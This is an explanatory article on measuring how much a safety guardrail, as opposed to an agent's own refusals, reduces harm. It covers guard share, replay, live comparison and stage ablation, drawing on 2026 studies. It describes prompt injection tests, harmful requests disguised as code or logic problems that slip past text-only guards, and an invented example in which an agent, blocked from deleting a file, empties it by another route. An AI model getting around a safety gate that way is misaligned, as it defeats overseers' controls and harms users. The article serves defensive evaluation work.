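# Separating a guardrail's effect from the agent's own choices in safety evaluation

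## What a safety layer's effect is, and why one safety score does not show it

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it run shell commands, edit files, send mail or query a database. It keeps working until it treats the task as finished. Developers usually add a safety layer, a component outside the model that can block or alter the actions the model proposes. The layer may be a second language model that looks for dangerous requests, a list of permitted actions, or a person who approves actions. Evaluators test the agent and safety layer together, often by planting hostile instructions in the material the agent reads (prompt injection). They report a single figure such as the attack success rate, the share of attacked cases in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

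When that figure is low, it is usually because the layer stopped the model in some cases and the model declined on its own in others. Anyone who wants to loosen the layer, or put a different model behind it, needs to know how much each contributed. Most experiments that try to measure this are 2026 preprints by single teams, so the individual numbers warrant some caution even where the method is sound.

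### The agent loop, and where a safety layer sits in it

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. The program around the model assembles a prompt from its instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model then generates either a final answer or a tool call, such as a request to list the files in a folder. The program executes the call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model gives a final answer, which can take hundreds of calls.

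The model only proposes calls, and ordinary software runs them. A gate is a safety layer that allows or rejects each proposed call before it runs. Everything the model reads at a given step is its context. In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so a tool result or refusal that enters the context stays there for every later step, at least until the program condenses a long history into a summary.

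An input filter acts earlier, screening the user's request. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for agent developers, says these filters run only for the first agent in a chain and recommends placing checks next to the tool that causes the side effect. OpenAI's *Guardrails*, a reference page for the same toolkit, notes that input filters run in parallel with the model by default, so the model may already have run tools by the time a filter is triggered.

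What a gate does after rejecting a call affects measurement at least as much as the method it uses to check calls. A stopping gate ends the episode (one complete run of the agent on one task) at the first call it rejects. A retry gate refuses the call, returns a message to the agent, and lets it continue. In OpenAI's toolkit, the same check can return a value that skips the call and gives the agent a message, or one that throws an error and halts the run. OpenAI's *Quickstart*, written for a companion library, describes a single setting for this choice, with block-and-continue as the default. Two evaluations of "the same guardrail" could easily differ on that setting and measure different things.

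Real products combine the two. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a gate in which a guard, a classifier that labels prompts or actions as safe or unsafe, judges a coding agent's riskier tool calls. The agent receives each denial as a tool result, with the reason and an instruction to look for a safer path without trying to get around the block. After 3 denials in a row or 20 in total, the program stops the model and turns to the human, or ends the process if there is no human to ask. Auto mode also includes a probe that scans tool results for injected instructions and adds a warning to the agent's context when it detects them. The probe blocks nothing, but its warnings can change what the agent does, and a count of blocks would miss that effect.

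### One episode, two outcomes

For one attacked episode, let $Y(1)$ be the outcome with the safety layer and $Y(0)$ the outcome without it, each equal to 1 if harm occurs and 0 if it does not. Statisticians call these two values potential outcomes. The harm the layer prevents in that episode is $Y(0)-Y(1)$. We cannot calculate this difference from the episode's record, because the episode ran either with the layer or without it, and the record contains only the outcome that occurred.

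An episode may be safe with or without the layer, harmful either way, harmful only without the layer, or harmful only with it. If a guarded run ends safely, the episode may be safe either way or harmful only without the layer, and the outcome alone doesn't show which. A safety score counts both cases together. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) makes the corresponding point about monitors on chat prompts, that catching a request adds nothing if the model would have refused it anyway.

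There is some evidence that an execution can be harmful only with the layer. For *AgentGuard* (2026), a study of guardrails for coding agents, three reviewers compared 300 guarded executions with the unguarded baseline. They found 129 in which the layer prevented an abnormal action and 32 in which it had adverse effects. Most of these 32 lost legitimate work, but in 7 the reviewers saw abnormal behaviour that was absent from the baseline. Seven is a small number, and a second unguarded run might have contained the same behaviour by chance.

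An evaluator also has to specify what "without the layer" means. Anthropic reports that its full classifier pipeline let through 17% of 52 dangerous actions taken from real sessions. The company calls this a substantial improvement for users who would otherwise skip all permission checks, and arguably a regression for users who would otherwise review every request carefully. The evaluator also has to specify what the prompt contains without the layer. According to Bolin, Codex gives the model a message about its sandbox and when to ask for permission. Removing both the restriction and the message changes the model's first input, before any block could occur. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026), a study of rule-based guardrails, keeps the full written policy in the prompt under every condition, so its comparison measures only the effect of enforcement on an agent that has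 already read the rules.

Evaluators can narrow the uncertainty by recording attempts as well as outcomes. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), Llama 3.1 attempted a violation in 82% of cases under one kind of stress test, but violations took effect in only 41% of cases. An evaluation that recorded only outcomes would have reported the 41% and understated by half how often the base policy (the underlying model's own way of choosing actions) led to an attempted violation.

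### Three quantities and the decisions they serve

An estimand is the quantity an experiment is designed to estimate. The question "How much does the safety layer contribute?" can refer to at least three estimands.

The guard share is the fraction of a guarded system's refusals that come from the guard, or $G/(G+M)$ for $G$ guard blocks and $M$ refusals by the model itself. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) define it in *0%, 45%, or 99%* for chat models, where a block replaces the model's response, so each refusal comes from either the guard or the model. As the title indicates, the share for one unchanged guard ranged from 0% to 99%. The share shows how many of the refusals that a results table attributes to the defence came from the guard. Zhang and colleagues state that it does not measure prevented harm. A guard with a share of 99% might be blocking only requests that the model would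 have refused.

The fixed-request effect is the difference a safety layer makes to what happens to one given proposed call. Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, submits one and the same request $q$ to two policies, here called A and B, and subtracts one result from the other:

$$\text{effect}(q)=H_A(q)-H_B(q)$$

$H_A(q)$ is 1 if the request lies outside the user's task and the system executes it under policy A, and 0 otherwise; $H_B(q)$ is the same for policy B. If $H_A(q) - H_B(q)$ is negative, A stopped a harmful request that B would have let through. Because both policies receive the identical request, neither can look better just because the model happened to generate a safer request for it. This difference is the quantity to use when choosing between two authorization policies, because it compares how they treat the same call.

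The end-to-end effect is the difference a safety layer makes to the outcome of whole episodes, including the agent's reactions to it. In potential-outcomes notation, it is the average over episodes $E[Y(0)]-E[Y(1)]$. An organisation needs to know this effect before it approves a deployment or tightens a gate already in use, because what the agent does after a refusal also affects users.

These quantities are easy to confuse. Anthropic measured its 17% miss rate on a fixed set of recorded actions, so it describes how the classifier treats given calls. In the product, calls pass through a retry gate, and the rate of dangerous outcomes also depends on what Claude tries next.

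### An invented example with 30 episodes

In a hypothetical example, an agent works through 30 episodes, each with a planted instruction to delete a file it is not allowed to delete. The agent ignores the instruction in 10 episodes and proposes the forbidden deletion in 20. A retry gate blocks 15 of the 20. After 4 of those blocks, the agent effectively deletes the file in a way the gate permits, for example by emptying it with the ordinary editing tool.

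| What happens with the gate on | Episodes | Result with the gate | Result without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent ignores the attack | 10 | File safe | File safe |
| The agent proposes the deletion and the gate misses it | 5 | File lost | File lost |
| The gate blocks the deletion and the agent finds another route | 4 | File lost | File lost |
| The gate blocks the deletion and the agent does not get around it | 11 | File safe | File lost |

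The system is safe in 21 of 30 episodes. The gate made 15 blocks, and if the 10 ignored attacks count as the model's own refusals, the gate's guard share is 15 out of 25, or 60%. An evaluator could also use replay, which applies the gate's rule to the recorded calls without asking the model to choose again. The rule rejects 15 of the 20 proposed deletions, so the evaluator would credit the gate with preventing 15 harms. But the gate's end-to-end effect is 11 fewer deleted files, because 20 would have been deleted without it and 9 were deleted with it.

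All of these figures are correct, but the others can't be worked out from the score of 21. An agent that ignores the attack 21 times, behind a gate that never blocks anything, also scores 21 out of 30, and the gate's end-to-end effect is zero. If the gate stayed the same but the agent found another route after all 15 blocks, replay would still credit the gate with 15 prevented harms, but 20 files would be lost and the end-to-end effect would be zero. If a stopping gate with the same rule had ended each episode at the block, the 4 detours could not have happened and the effect would have been 15, matching replay. However, those 15 episodes would have ended before the agent finished the user's legitimate task.

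The right-hand column of the table is based on the unstated assumption that each of the 20 proposed deletions would have worked if nothing had blocked it. Real tool calls fail for ordinary reasons, such as a wrong file name or a missing argument. In Hagverdiyev's experiment, about one in five out-of-scope requests failed even under the broadest credentials, and he insists that such failures must not be credited to the defence. If 4 of the 15 blocked deletions had contained a typing error that would have made them fail anyway, replaying them against a working copy of the tools would show that the gate prevented 11 harms, while a count of blocks would still give 15.

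### A block changes every later step

The gap between 15 and 11 arises because a rejection blocks the call and also changes the model's input. When a retry gate rejects a call, a refusal message enters the context in place of the tool's output, and the model chooses its next action from that altered context. The next tool result then differs too, and so on to the end of the episode. The environment also diverges, because the blocked call never changed any files.

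*OSGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for agents that operate a computer, evaluates the same guard in two ways. On prepared test items, the guard labels one proposed action and the evaluation ends there. During full tasks, the guard sends its objection back to the agent, which proposes a revised action from the same screen. Accuracy on the prepared items does not measure the revised actions, because those actions did not exist when the items were written.

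A trace is the step-by-step record of one episode, including inputs, proposed calls, tool results and outcomes. A trace recorded with no gate in force is good evidence about a new gate up to the first deviation, which is the first step at which the new gate would have acted differently. After that step, the trace describes a history that the gate would have prevented. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) notes that under a retry gate the agent acts after a refusal, and these logs contain no refusals. Collecting more logs of the same sort does not help.

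An analyst also cannot correct for this by assuming that replay always makes the gate look better than it is. A refusal might lead the agent to look for a way around it, as in the 4 invented episodes. But it might also make the agent suspicious of the planted text, so that it drops two further harmful calls that the gate would have missed. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* states that Claude usually finds a safer way to proceed after a block, or asks. That is a vendor's description of its own product, and a different model behind the same gate could react differently. Hagverdiyev holds the request fixed across policies but analyses the agent's next decision separately, because a denial changes what the model observes.

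### Two runs differ even when nothing changes

Running each episode twice, once with the gate and once without, does not isolate the gate's effect, because the two runs can also differ by chance. In a live run, the model chooses every action afresh and receives any responses from the safety layer, so the comparison does include the agent's reactions. But a language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the program normally draws each token at random from the probabilities that the model assigns. A setting called temperature controls how widely the draws spread. A different draw early on can send the agent to a different file or tool and change the rest of the episode.

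Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much an agent's score varies when the same test is repeated. They ran several coding agents ten times each on the same 500 software tasks, for 60,000 runs in all. The score from a single pass through the tasks varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the pass. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory makes the model always pick its most likely token, did not remove the variation, because rounding and the way servers batch requests still alter the output. Runs of the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. One agent solved 34.4% of tasks on average, but an estimated 52.9% at least once in five attempts and only 15.5% on all five.

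Results for individual episodes vary more between runs than totals do. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, one model scored 0.80 on a task in one run and 0.10 on the same task in another. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026), a study of web agents, notes that two runs with nearly identical overall success rates can still differ on a meaningful fraction of the tasks. An evaluator who sees harm in an episode without the gate and no harm with it has therefore learned very little about that episode. The end-to-end effect has to be an average because even without the layer, the same episode can have a range of outcomes.

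Random variation can also look like a component's effect. *CausalOdyssey* (2026), a study of a system that ranks possible diagnoses for patients with rare diseases, shows this by accident. The researchers removed, one at a time, components that run after the ranking and cannot affect it. The scores still shifted by up to 2.4 percentage points across 624 patients, because each test called the ranking model again. Taken at face value, the largest shift would have meant that one of those components was harming the system.

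For the invented example this is sobering. Suppose the evaluator had obtained its totals from two separate batches of 30 live runs, with 20 deletions in one and 9 in the other. Treating the episodes as independent, the standard error of the difference between the two rates is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.667\times0.333}{30}+\frac{0.3\times0.7}{30}}\approx0.12$$

or about 3.6 episodes out of 30. A conventional 95% interval around the effect of 11 would run from roughly 4 to 18. The gate plainly does something, but this experiment could not distinguish an effect of 11 from the 15 that replay reports. More runs would narrow the interval, at a cost: *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* puts a single pass through one agent benchmark at about 80 US dollars and concedes that its statistical tests may detect only large effects.

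### What each method holds fixed

Researchers have responded by keeping different parts of the episode fixed. Ablation means removing or disabling a component to measure what it contributed. A snapshot is a saved state of the environment and the agent's context. An episode can resume from a snapshot, so two runs can share everything up to a chosen step.

| Method | What the evaluator does | What stays fixed | What it estimates |
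|---|---|---|---|
| Counting by source | Assigns each refusal in finished runs to the layer or the model | The runs themselves | Guard share |
| Ablation | Disables one component and repeats the test | Tasks, model and remaining components | That component's contribution, given the others |
| Replay | Applies a rule to recorded calls | Each proposed call and the state before it | Fixed-request effect |
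| Live comparison | Runs whole episodes with and without the layer | Tasks, starting state and model | End-to-end effect |
| Branching from a snapshot | Resumes episodes from a saved step under a different rule | Environment and context up to that step | The effect from that step onward |

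## Counting who refused: a guard in front of a chat model

A chat model with a guard in front of it is the simplest case to measure because there is only one prompt and one response, with no tools or later steps for a block to change. If the guard labels the prompt unsafe, the system returns a fixed refusal sentence instead of a response from the model. Otherwise, the model receives the prompt unaltered and either answers or refuses in its own words. Zhang and colleagues defined the guard share for this setting.

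### Counting from stored responses

Since no response can be both a guard block and a model refusal, an evaluator can search the stored responses for the fixed sentence, count the matches as $G$, and count the refusals among the remaining responses as $M$. This requires no new runs or access to the guard's internals.

$G$ is exact, but $M$ depends on who or what judges whether a response is a refusal. Zhang and colleagues used a language model, GPT-5 mini, as the judge, and a second pass over the same responses changed the counts by no more than one point. Cruder detectors can mistake answers for refusals. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026), a study of an input and output filter, a keyword search recorded three refusals of harmless prompts when the model ran without the filter, but one of them was a good answer to a question about pineapples joining political parties.

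Counting refusals requires a refusal judge, because treating every response that isn't a successful attack as a refusal gives the wrong count. Some responses are evasive or off-topic without refusing anything, and others refuse and then partly comply. In Zhang and colleagues' data, the harm judge and the refusal judge both flagged 259 of 5,000 responses. This overlap doesn't affect the guard share, which uses only blocks and refusals.

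To count who refused, an evaluator also needs to know about every filter in the pipeline. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a page for developers, describes classifiers on the company's servers that can cut off a response, which then carries the stop reason "refusal". An evaluator who adds a guard to such a service has two guards, and might credit the model with refusals that came from the provider's classifiers. Zhang and colleagues received empty responses from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 82–93% of one type of prompt. They attributed these to the provider's filter and excluded the affected results from their analysis of one defence.

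Some defences paraphrase the prompt or have the model rewrite its answer instead of blocking. They leave no fixed sentence to search for, so the guard share is undefined for them.

### One guard with shares of 0%, 45% and 99%

The guard in the main experiment was WildGuard, an open classifier from the Allen Institute for AI that reads only text. It stood in front of two open-weight models, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B, both of which accept images and text. Each cell of the experiment used 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, at temperature zero. In most cells the requests were disguised as either a programming exercise ("code" below) or a problem in formal logic ("logic").

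The three conditions differed in what the guard received. In one, the request reached the model through a channel the guard did not read. In another, the guard read the same disguised text as the model. In the third, the evaluator gave the guard the plain request and the model the disguised one.

| What the guard received | Model and disguise | Guard blocks | Model refusals | Guard share | Attack success without → with guard |
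|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No part of the request | InternVL3, none | 0 | 91 | 0% | 8% → 7% |
| No part of the request | Pixtral, none | 0 | 36 | 0% | 60% → 59% |
| The text as sent | InternVL3, code | 28 | 34 | 45% | 57% → 48% |
| The text as sent | InternVL3, logic | 30 | 44 | 41% | 39% → 25% |
| The text as sent | Pixtral, code | 28 | 35 | 44% | 60% → 44% |
| The text as sent | Pixtral, logic | 30 | 43 | 41% | 51% → 31% |
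| The plain request | InternVL3, code | 98 | 1 | 99% | 57% → 1% |
| The plain request | InternVL3, logic | 98 | 1 | 99% | 39% → 1% |
| The plain request | Pixtral, code | 98 | 1 | 99% | 60% → 1% |
| The plain request | Pixtral, logic | 98 | 1 | 99% | 51% → 1% |

For InternVL3 with the code disguise, the guard that read the text as sent has a share of

$$\frac{G}{G+M}=\frac{28}{28+34}\approx45\%$$

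The other 38 responses were neither blocks nor refusals, and 35 of them were plainly harmful.

The zeros come from the test software, not from WildGuard's accuracy. WildGuard blocked all 100 of the same undisguised requests when they arrived as text. When they arrived through the other channel, the software dropped that part of the input before calling the guard, so the guard had nothing to classify. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this with harmless requests. WildGuard blocked none of the 300 inputs sent through the unread channel, 200 of which were benign. Counting only its misses on harmful requests would have made it look like a bad classifier.

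The 99% share is a product of the evaluation. The benchmark supplies the plain version of each disguised request, and software with a single "prompt" field can easily pass it to the guard, which would not have it in deployment. This makes the guard's benefit look much larger. On InternVL3 with the code disguise, attack success fell by 56 points when the guard was given the plain request and by 9 when it was given what the attacker sent. For the other three combinations, the drops were 38 to 59 points with the plain request and 14 to 20 with the disguised one.

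The same substitution can make a defence with no measurable benefit look useful. ECSO, a defence that has the model check its own answer and rewrite it if necessary, cut attack success by 8 to 38 points when its internal prompts contained the plain request. With the text as sent, attack success changed by −2, −7, −1 and +4 points, none statistically significant. The plain request made no detectable difference at the step that judges whether the answer is harmful, where Zhang and colleagues had predicted it would help most. Where the effect was large, most of it came from the step that writes the replacement answer, because the model then received the undisguised request and refused it.

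How common this error is in published work remains unclear. Zhang and colleagues inspected the code of four other test programs and one widely used benchmark. They found records that store the plain and disguised text side by side without marking which is which, but they found no published result that had been inflated by confusing the two. They call this a structural hazard, and their only example is the gap in their own ECSO measurements.

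These results come from one team's preprint. The team devised the decomposition after collecting the first batch of data, so it registered two predictions and tested them on 20 cells it had not yet examined, and both held. It then collected the comparison of plain and disguised text a second time. With WildGuard, attack success was originally higher with the disguised text than with the plain request by 24, 47, 30 and 43 points; in the repeat, the gaps were 21, 44, 24 and 43. The ECSO results were less stable, and one of the four gaps fell from 23 points to 10. Absolute attack success rates depend heavily on the judge. Four judges scoring identical responses differed by a factor of two to four, though they agreed on the direction of the ECSO contrasts they scored.

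### Why the guard share is not a causal effect

The guard share does not measure prevented harm. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Llama Guard 3, another text-only guard, blocked 81 of the same 100 undisguised requests in front of both InternVL3 and Pixtral. Its guard share was 84% with InternVL3 and 89% with Pixtral. But adding the guard left attack success at 5% with InternVL3 and reduced it from 45% to 9% with Pixtral.

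The difference comes from the models. Without any guard, InternVL3 refused 96 of the 100 requests and Pixtral refused 14. Most of the requests the guard blocked for InternVL3 were therefore ones the model would have refused anyway, which the share doesn't show.

Because there is only one step, measuring the harm prevented is simple too. Let $Y_i(0)$ be 1 if the model would answer request $i$ harmfully with no guard present, and 0 otherwise. An unblocked request reaches the model unchanged, so the guard makes a difference only where it blocks:

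$$\text{harm prevented}=\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{blocked}}Y_i(0)$$

Apart from run-to-run variation, this equals the drop in the number of successful attacks. The chat setting is convenient mainly because the fixed-request effect, averaged over the requests, equals the end-to-end effect there.

Applied to the four cells in which WildGuard read the text as sent, the sum gives a rather deflating result. The guard blocked 116 requests and the number of successful attacks fell by 59, so about half the blocks prevented harm. A guard that blocked the same number of requests in each cell at random would have prevented about 60:

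$$0.57\times28+0.39\times30+0.60\times28+0.51\times30\approx60$$

This means that the disguised requests WildGuard caught were, on average, no more likely to get a harmful answer from the model than the ones it missed. It doesn't show that WildGuard can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones, because all the requests were harmful. In the repeat collection WildGuard did better, with 115 blocks and 76 fewer successful attacks, compared with about 61 fewer expected from random blocking. With 100 requests per cell and scores that drift by several points between collections, it is hard to say more than that WildGuard was somewhere between no better and moderately better than random blocking at stopping attacks that would have succeeded.

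A published table can sometimes bound the number of refusals a filter caused, even without per-request data. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, the model without a filter answered 349 of 520 harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark and did not answer the other 171. The Jev filter blocked 517 of the 520. Only 3 requests got through, so at least 168 of the blocked requests were ones the model declined without the filter, and at most 349 blocks changed an answer to a refusal. These bounds assume that the model would respond the same way if asked again.

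That study's results were quite different for harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Jev blocked 24 of them and the model refused another 3, so the guard's share was 24/27, or 89%. Without the guard, the model had refused only 3, including the misclassified pineapple answer, so at least 21 of Jev's 24 blocks were new refusals. A guard can cause nearly all the unnecessary refusals even when many of the harmful prompts it blocks are ones the model would have refused anyway.

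*Safe Responses Matter* (Li and Zhan, 2026) treats this as a design fault of guards that read only the input. Such a guard has to decide without knowing whether the model would have responded safely, so it blocks requests that the model could have declined politely or answered with suitable advice. The paper proposes a guard that intervenes only when the model's actual response would be harmful, and reports that it matches the safety of existing methods with far fewer unnecessary refusals. If it works, the number of requests it blocks should be much closer to the number of harms it prevents than is the case for WildGuard, though confirming that would still take a run without the guard.

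### When the model already refuses almost everything

With InternVL3 and undisguised text, attack success was 5% without a guard, so no guard could have lowered it by more than 5 points. WildGuard blocked all 100 requests and lowered it to 0%, while Llama Guard 3 blocked 81 and left it at 5%. An evaluator who compared only these final scores would conclude that both systems were safe but learn very little about either guard.

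*WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the guard of that name, contains a larger example. It tested five guards around two versions of the same chat model, Tulu 2, one with safety training against the type of attack in the test and one without. The guards checked both prompts and responses, and the test used 2,000 harmful prompts and 250 benign ones.

| Guard | Attack success, model without the safety training | Attack success, model with it | Benign prompts refused, model with it |
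|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.8% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| WildGuard | 2.4% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Aegis-Guard, defensive | 12.4% | 0.9% | 16.8% |
| MD-Judge | 25.7% | 1.9% | 10.1% |
| Aegis-Guard, permissive | 32.7% | 1.7% | 4.0% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 53.1% | 1.9% | 1.6% |

Attack success rates range from 2.4% to 53.1% when the guards are in front of the untrained model, but only from 0.7% to 1.9% in front of the trained one. There, Llama Guard 2 ties with MD-Judge, even though it let through more than half of the attacks on the untrained model. Adding the defensive Aegis-Guard to the trained model lowered attack success by 1.4 percentage points but still raised refusals of benign prompts from 1.2% to 16.8%.

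Testing the guard in front of a weaker model restores the contrast but measures something different. The drop from 79.8% to 2.4% is WildGuard's effect on a model that nobody concerned about safety would deploy unprotected. The owner of a well-trained model would get something closer to the drop from 2.3% to 0.7%. A guard that appears to add nothing today may still be worth having, because somebody may later find an attack that defeats the model's training. A test in which the model refuses nearly everything provides no evidence about how the guard would perform against such an attack. Agent benchmarks run on strong models have the same problem.

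### Where the count breaks down for agents

The count is exact only when each prompt ends in one response from one source. A tool-using agent behind a retry gate can act again after a block, so one episode may contain several blocks and also a refusal by the model.

Suppose an agent tries three times to delete a protected file. The gate blocks each attempt, and the agent then tells the user that it won't delete the file. Counting events gives $G=3$ and $M=1$, a guard share of 75%. Counting episodes gives one episode that counts toward both $G$ and $M$. If the agent had refused after one block, the guard's share of events would have been 50%, and after ten blocks, 91%. The file is equally safe in each case, but the guard's share rises the more often the agent tries to delete it.

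Model refusals are also harder to find in agents than in chat models. A chat model that declines a request writes a reply that a judge can label, but an agent that reads a planted instruction and ignores it may simply continue with the user's task, leaving no refusal in the trace. A stopping gate prevents a second attempt after a block. However, if it ends an episode at the twelfth step, the agent may already have silently ignored several planted instructions, and the count would credit the whole episode to the gate.

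## Switching off one stage of a layered gateway

Many safety layers have several stages, so evaluators also need to know which stage stopped an attack. Typically, fast checks run first and a slower model examines whatever they flag. *ADR* (2026), a detection system for companies' AI agents, has a first tier that flags suspicious events and a second that investigates them in depth. Developers want to know whether each stage is worth running. They usually do an ablation, switching off one stage and treating the number of extra attacks that get through as that stage's contribution. *Spider-Sense* (2026), which presents an agent defence with a coarse and a fine screening stage, removes one or the other "to isolate their effects".

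Removing a stage can also change which rules apply to the inputs it used to handle, so the measured effect of the stage includes the effect of that rule change. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion, Substitution, Repair and Transplant*, measured this effect in BARBICAN, a gateway built by their own research group. Switching off its neural classifier lost 673 detected attacks, but the classifier's answers could have changed at most 152 decisions.

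### BARBICAN's tiers and its borderline inputs

BARBICAN sits between a language model and the tools it calls through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between models and tools. Its design documents describe four tiers. The first matches the input against fixed patterns, such as known jailbreak phrases and suspicious shell commands. The second compares the input's meaning with stored examples and computes a risk score. The third sets two thresholds for that score, one for review and one for blocking. Inputs that score between the thresholds go to the fourth tier, a small neural classifier called the arbitrator, which labels each one malicious or benign.

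The gateway blocks every input labelled malicious, but it releases an input labelled benign only if further conditions hold. Inputs that remain unresolved would normally wait for a human reviewer. This evaluation had no reviewer, and a default rule blocked these inputs, a design known as failing closed.

An input under review can avoid the default in two ways. A benign verdict can pass a strict set of checks called the allow-hint rail, or the gateway can mark the input "allow_limited" because the remaining evidence against it is weak. The gateway executes an allow_limited request like any other, despite the name, and the researchers found no restriction on it anywhere in the code.

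The running code also contained components missing from the design documents. One of them, which the researchers call the post-allow escalation, blocks some requests after the policy stage has allowed them. An ablation based on those documents would not have tested it.

The benchmark had 25,000 prompts, half of them attacks, and BARBICAN's recorded accuracy was 88.26%. A control run with nothing switched off reproduced the recorded decision on every prompt. Repeated runs on the same machine were also identical, so a difference of a dozen decisions is meaningful here, though it would not be in most agent benchmarks.

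In the control run, the arbitrator received 7,453 "borderline" prompts. Because the earlier tiers had already done most of the sorting, 96.82% of these were attacks, compared with 30.11% of the prompts that never reached the arbitrator.

### Deletion, substitution, repair and transplant

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş distinguish four experiments that all go by the name of ablation.

| Operation | What the evaluator does | What stays in place | What the result shows |
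|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Switches the stage off and lets its inputs fall through | The other stages, but not the rules that exist only because of this one | What the stage and its attached rules contribute together |
| Substitution | Runs the stage but overwrites every verdict with the same constant | Routing, thresholds and enforcement | How much the verdicts matter |
| Repair | Corrects a fault in the stage | Routing, thresholds and enforcement | Whether the system benefits when the stage improves |
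| Transplant | Puts a different, independently tested classifier in the stage | Routing, thresholds and enforcement | Whether a stronger classifier would help |

If $P$ is the gateway's result and $c$ is the stage, deletion measures $P-P_{\neg c}$ and substitution measures $P-P_{c\leftarrow k}$, where $k$ is the constant verdict. Running substitution twice, once with "malicious" and once with "benign", shows the largest effect the verdicts can have in either direction.

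Substitution has a precedent in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) removes a component by replacing its output with whichever constant harms the network's performance least. Cruder replacements, such as setting the output to zero, can disrupt the rest of the network and make the component look more important than it is. Deleting a gateway stage causes a similar problem because it changes how the remaining stages handle inputs.

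### Why the default rule makes most of the blocks

The four runs below differ only in what the researchers did to the arbitrator. The table shows what happened to the same 7,453 prompts in each run, counting allow_limited as a release.

| Arbitrator | Blocked | Released | Decisions changed from the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working as recorded | 4,611 after a malicious verdict, 2,830 by the default rule | 12 | – |
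| Always answers "malicious" | 7,453 | 0 | 12 |
| Always answers "benign" | 7,301 by the default rule | 152 | 140 |
| Switched off | 6,767 by the post-allow escalation | 686 | 674 |

Of the 7,441 blocks in the control run, 98% would have happened even if the arbitrator had labeled every prompt benign. In the third row, where every malicious verdict is removed, the prompts stay in review and the default rule blocks 7,301 of them. Counting blocks by source in the first row makes the arbitrator look more important than the default rule, because it attributes 4,611 blocks to the arbitrator and 2,830 to the rule. The arbitrator prevents little harm despite its many blocks, like a guard in front of a chat model that already refuses nearly everything.

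In the last row, the policy stage allows the prompts, so they are no longer in review and the default rule for unresolved reviews doesn't apply. The post-allow escalation catches 6,767 of them, and the gateway releases the other 686, all but one of them attacks. Twelve of the 686 had also been released in the control run, so 674 decisions changed: 673 lost detections and one avoided false alarm. That is 4.8 times as many changes as forcing every verdict to "benign" produced, and the extra ones come from moving the prompts out of review.

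The result of switching off a stage therefore depends on what "off" means. If the gateway had blocked all the arbitrator's prompts when the arbitrator was off, only 12 decisions would have changed, because the control run released only 12. If the gateway had executed them all with no further checks, 7,441 would have changed. Readers can't tell which experiment was run from an ablation table labelled only "without the arbitrator".

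The result depends just as much on how allow_limited is treated. If a deployment enforced that state as a block, deleting the stage would change no decisions, and forcing every verdict to "benign" would change 12. The 4.8-fold gap is specific to BARBICAN's enforcement rules, as Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş acknowledge. The arbitrator has little influence under either treatment.

### A bound on what the stage can change

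Let $B$ be the inputs that reach the stage, and let $R$ be the subset of $B$ that the gateway would release after a benign verdict. A malicious verdict always leads to a block, so the verdict can affect the outcome only for inputs in $R$:

$$\text{decisions the verdicts can change}\;\le\;|R|$$

In BARBICAN, the two constant runs give $|R|=12+140=152$, or 0.61% of the benchmark. This assumes that the verdict on one prompt does not affect how the gateway handles later ones.

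All 152 of those prompts were attacks, so a stub that labels every input malicious without reading it would give the same answers as a perfect arbitrator. The stub raised recall, the share of attacks the gateway blocks, from 80.67% to 80.77%, which is the highest recall any classifier in that position could have achieved with the rest of the gateway unchanged.

The paper also gives a ceiling that an evaluator can calculate before testing any classifier. If $p$ is the share of attacks in $B$, a classifier can improve on the always-malicious stub by at most

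$$(1-p)\,|B|$$

decisions, which is the number of harmless inputs in $B$. The stub already blocks all the attacks, so a classifier can beat it only by letting harmless inputs through. For BARBICAN the ceiling is 237 decisions. The actual room for improvement was zero, because the release rules would not have let any of those 237 inputs through.

An invented example shows how the two limits differ. Suppose a gateway refers 10 requests to a classifier, 8 of them attacks and 2 harmless. A default rule blocks any request left unresolved, and a benign verdict can release only one of the attacks and one of the harmless requests. A perfect classifier blocks all 8 attacks and releases the one harmless request it can. A stub that always returns "malicious" also blocks all 8 attacks, and one that always returns "benign" still blocks 7. A perfect classifier therefore beats the always-malicious stub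 by only one decision, even though the group contains 2 harmless requests.

Now suppose the evaluator deletes the classifier and all 10 requests run unchecked. All 8 attacks succeed, so an ablation table would list 8 attacks as stopped by the classifier, even though its verdict could have changed the outcome of only one.

### Better classifiers, almost the same results

The arbitrator was broken because a wrong setting made its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, insert "unknown" markers between words. Its AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random attack above a random harmless input, was 0.392 across the whole benchmark, while guessing gives 0.5. Its verdicts were worse than chance throughout the recorded evaluation, but the gateway's accuracy figures did not show this.

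Correcting the setting raised the AUC to 0.855 but lowered the gateway's recall from 80.67% to 80.34%. The gateway lost 48 detections and gained 7. The repaired arbitrator labeled 2,747 prompts benign, up from 1,342. Because almost all the prompts it judged were malicious, 93.3% of those labels were wrong. The gateway did not act on most of them, but it released 53 prompts, up from 12. The false-positive rate, the share of harmless prompts that the gateway blocks, stayed at 4.16%.

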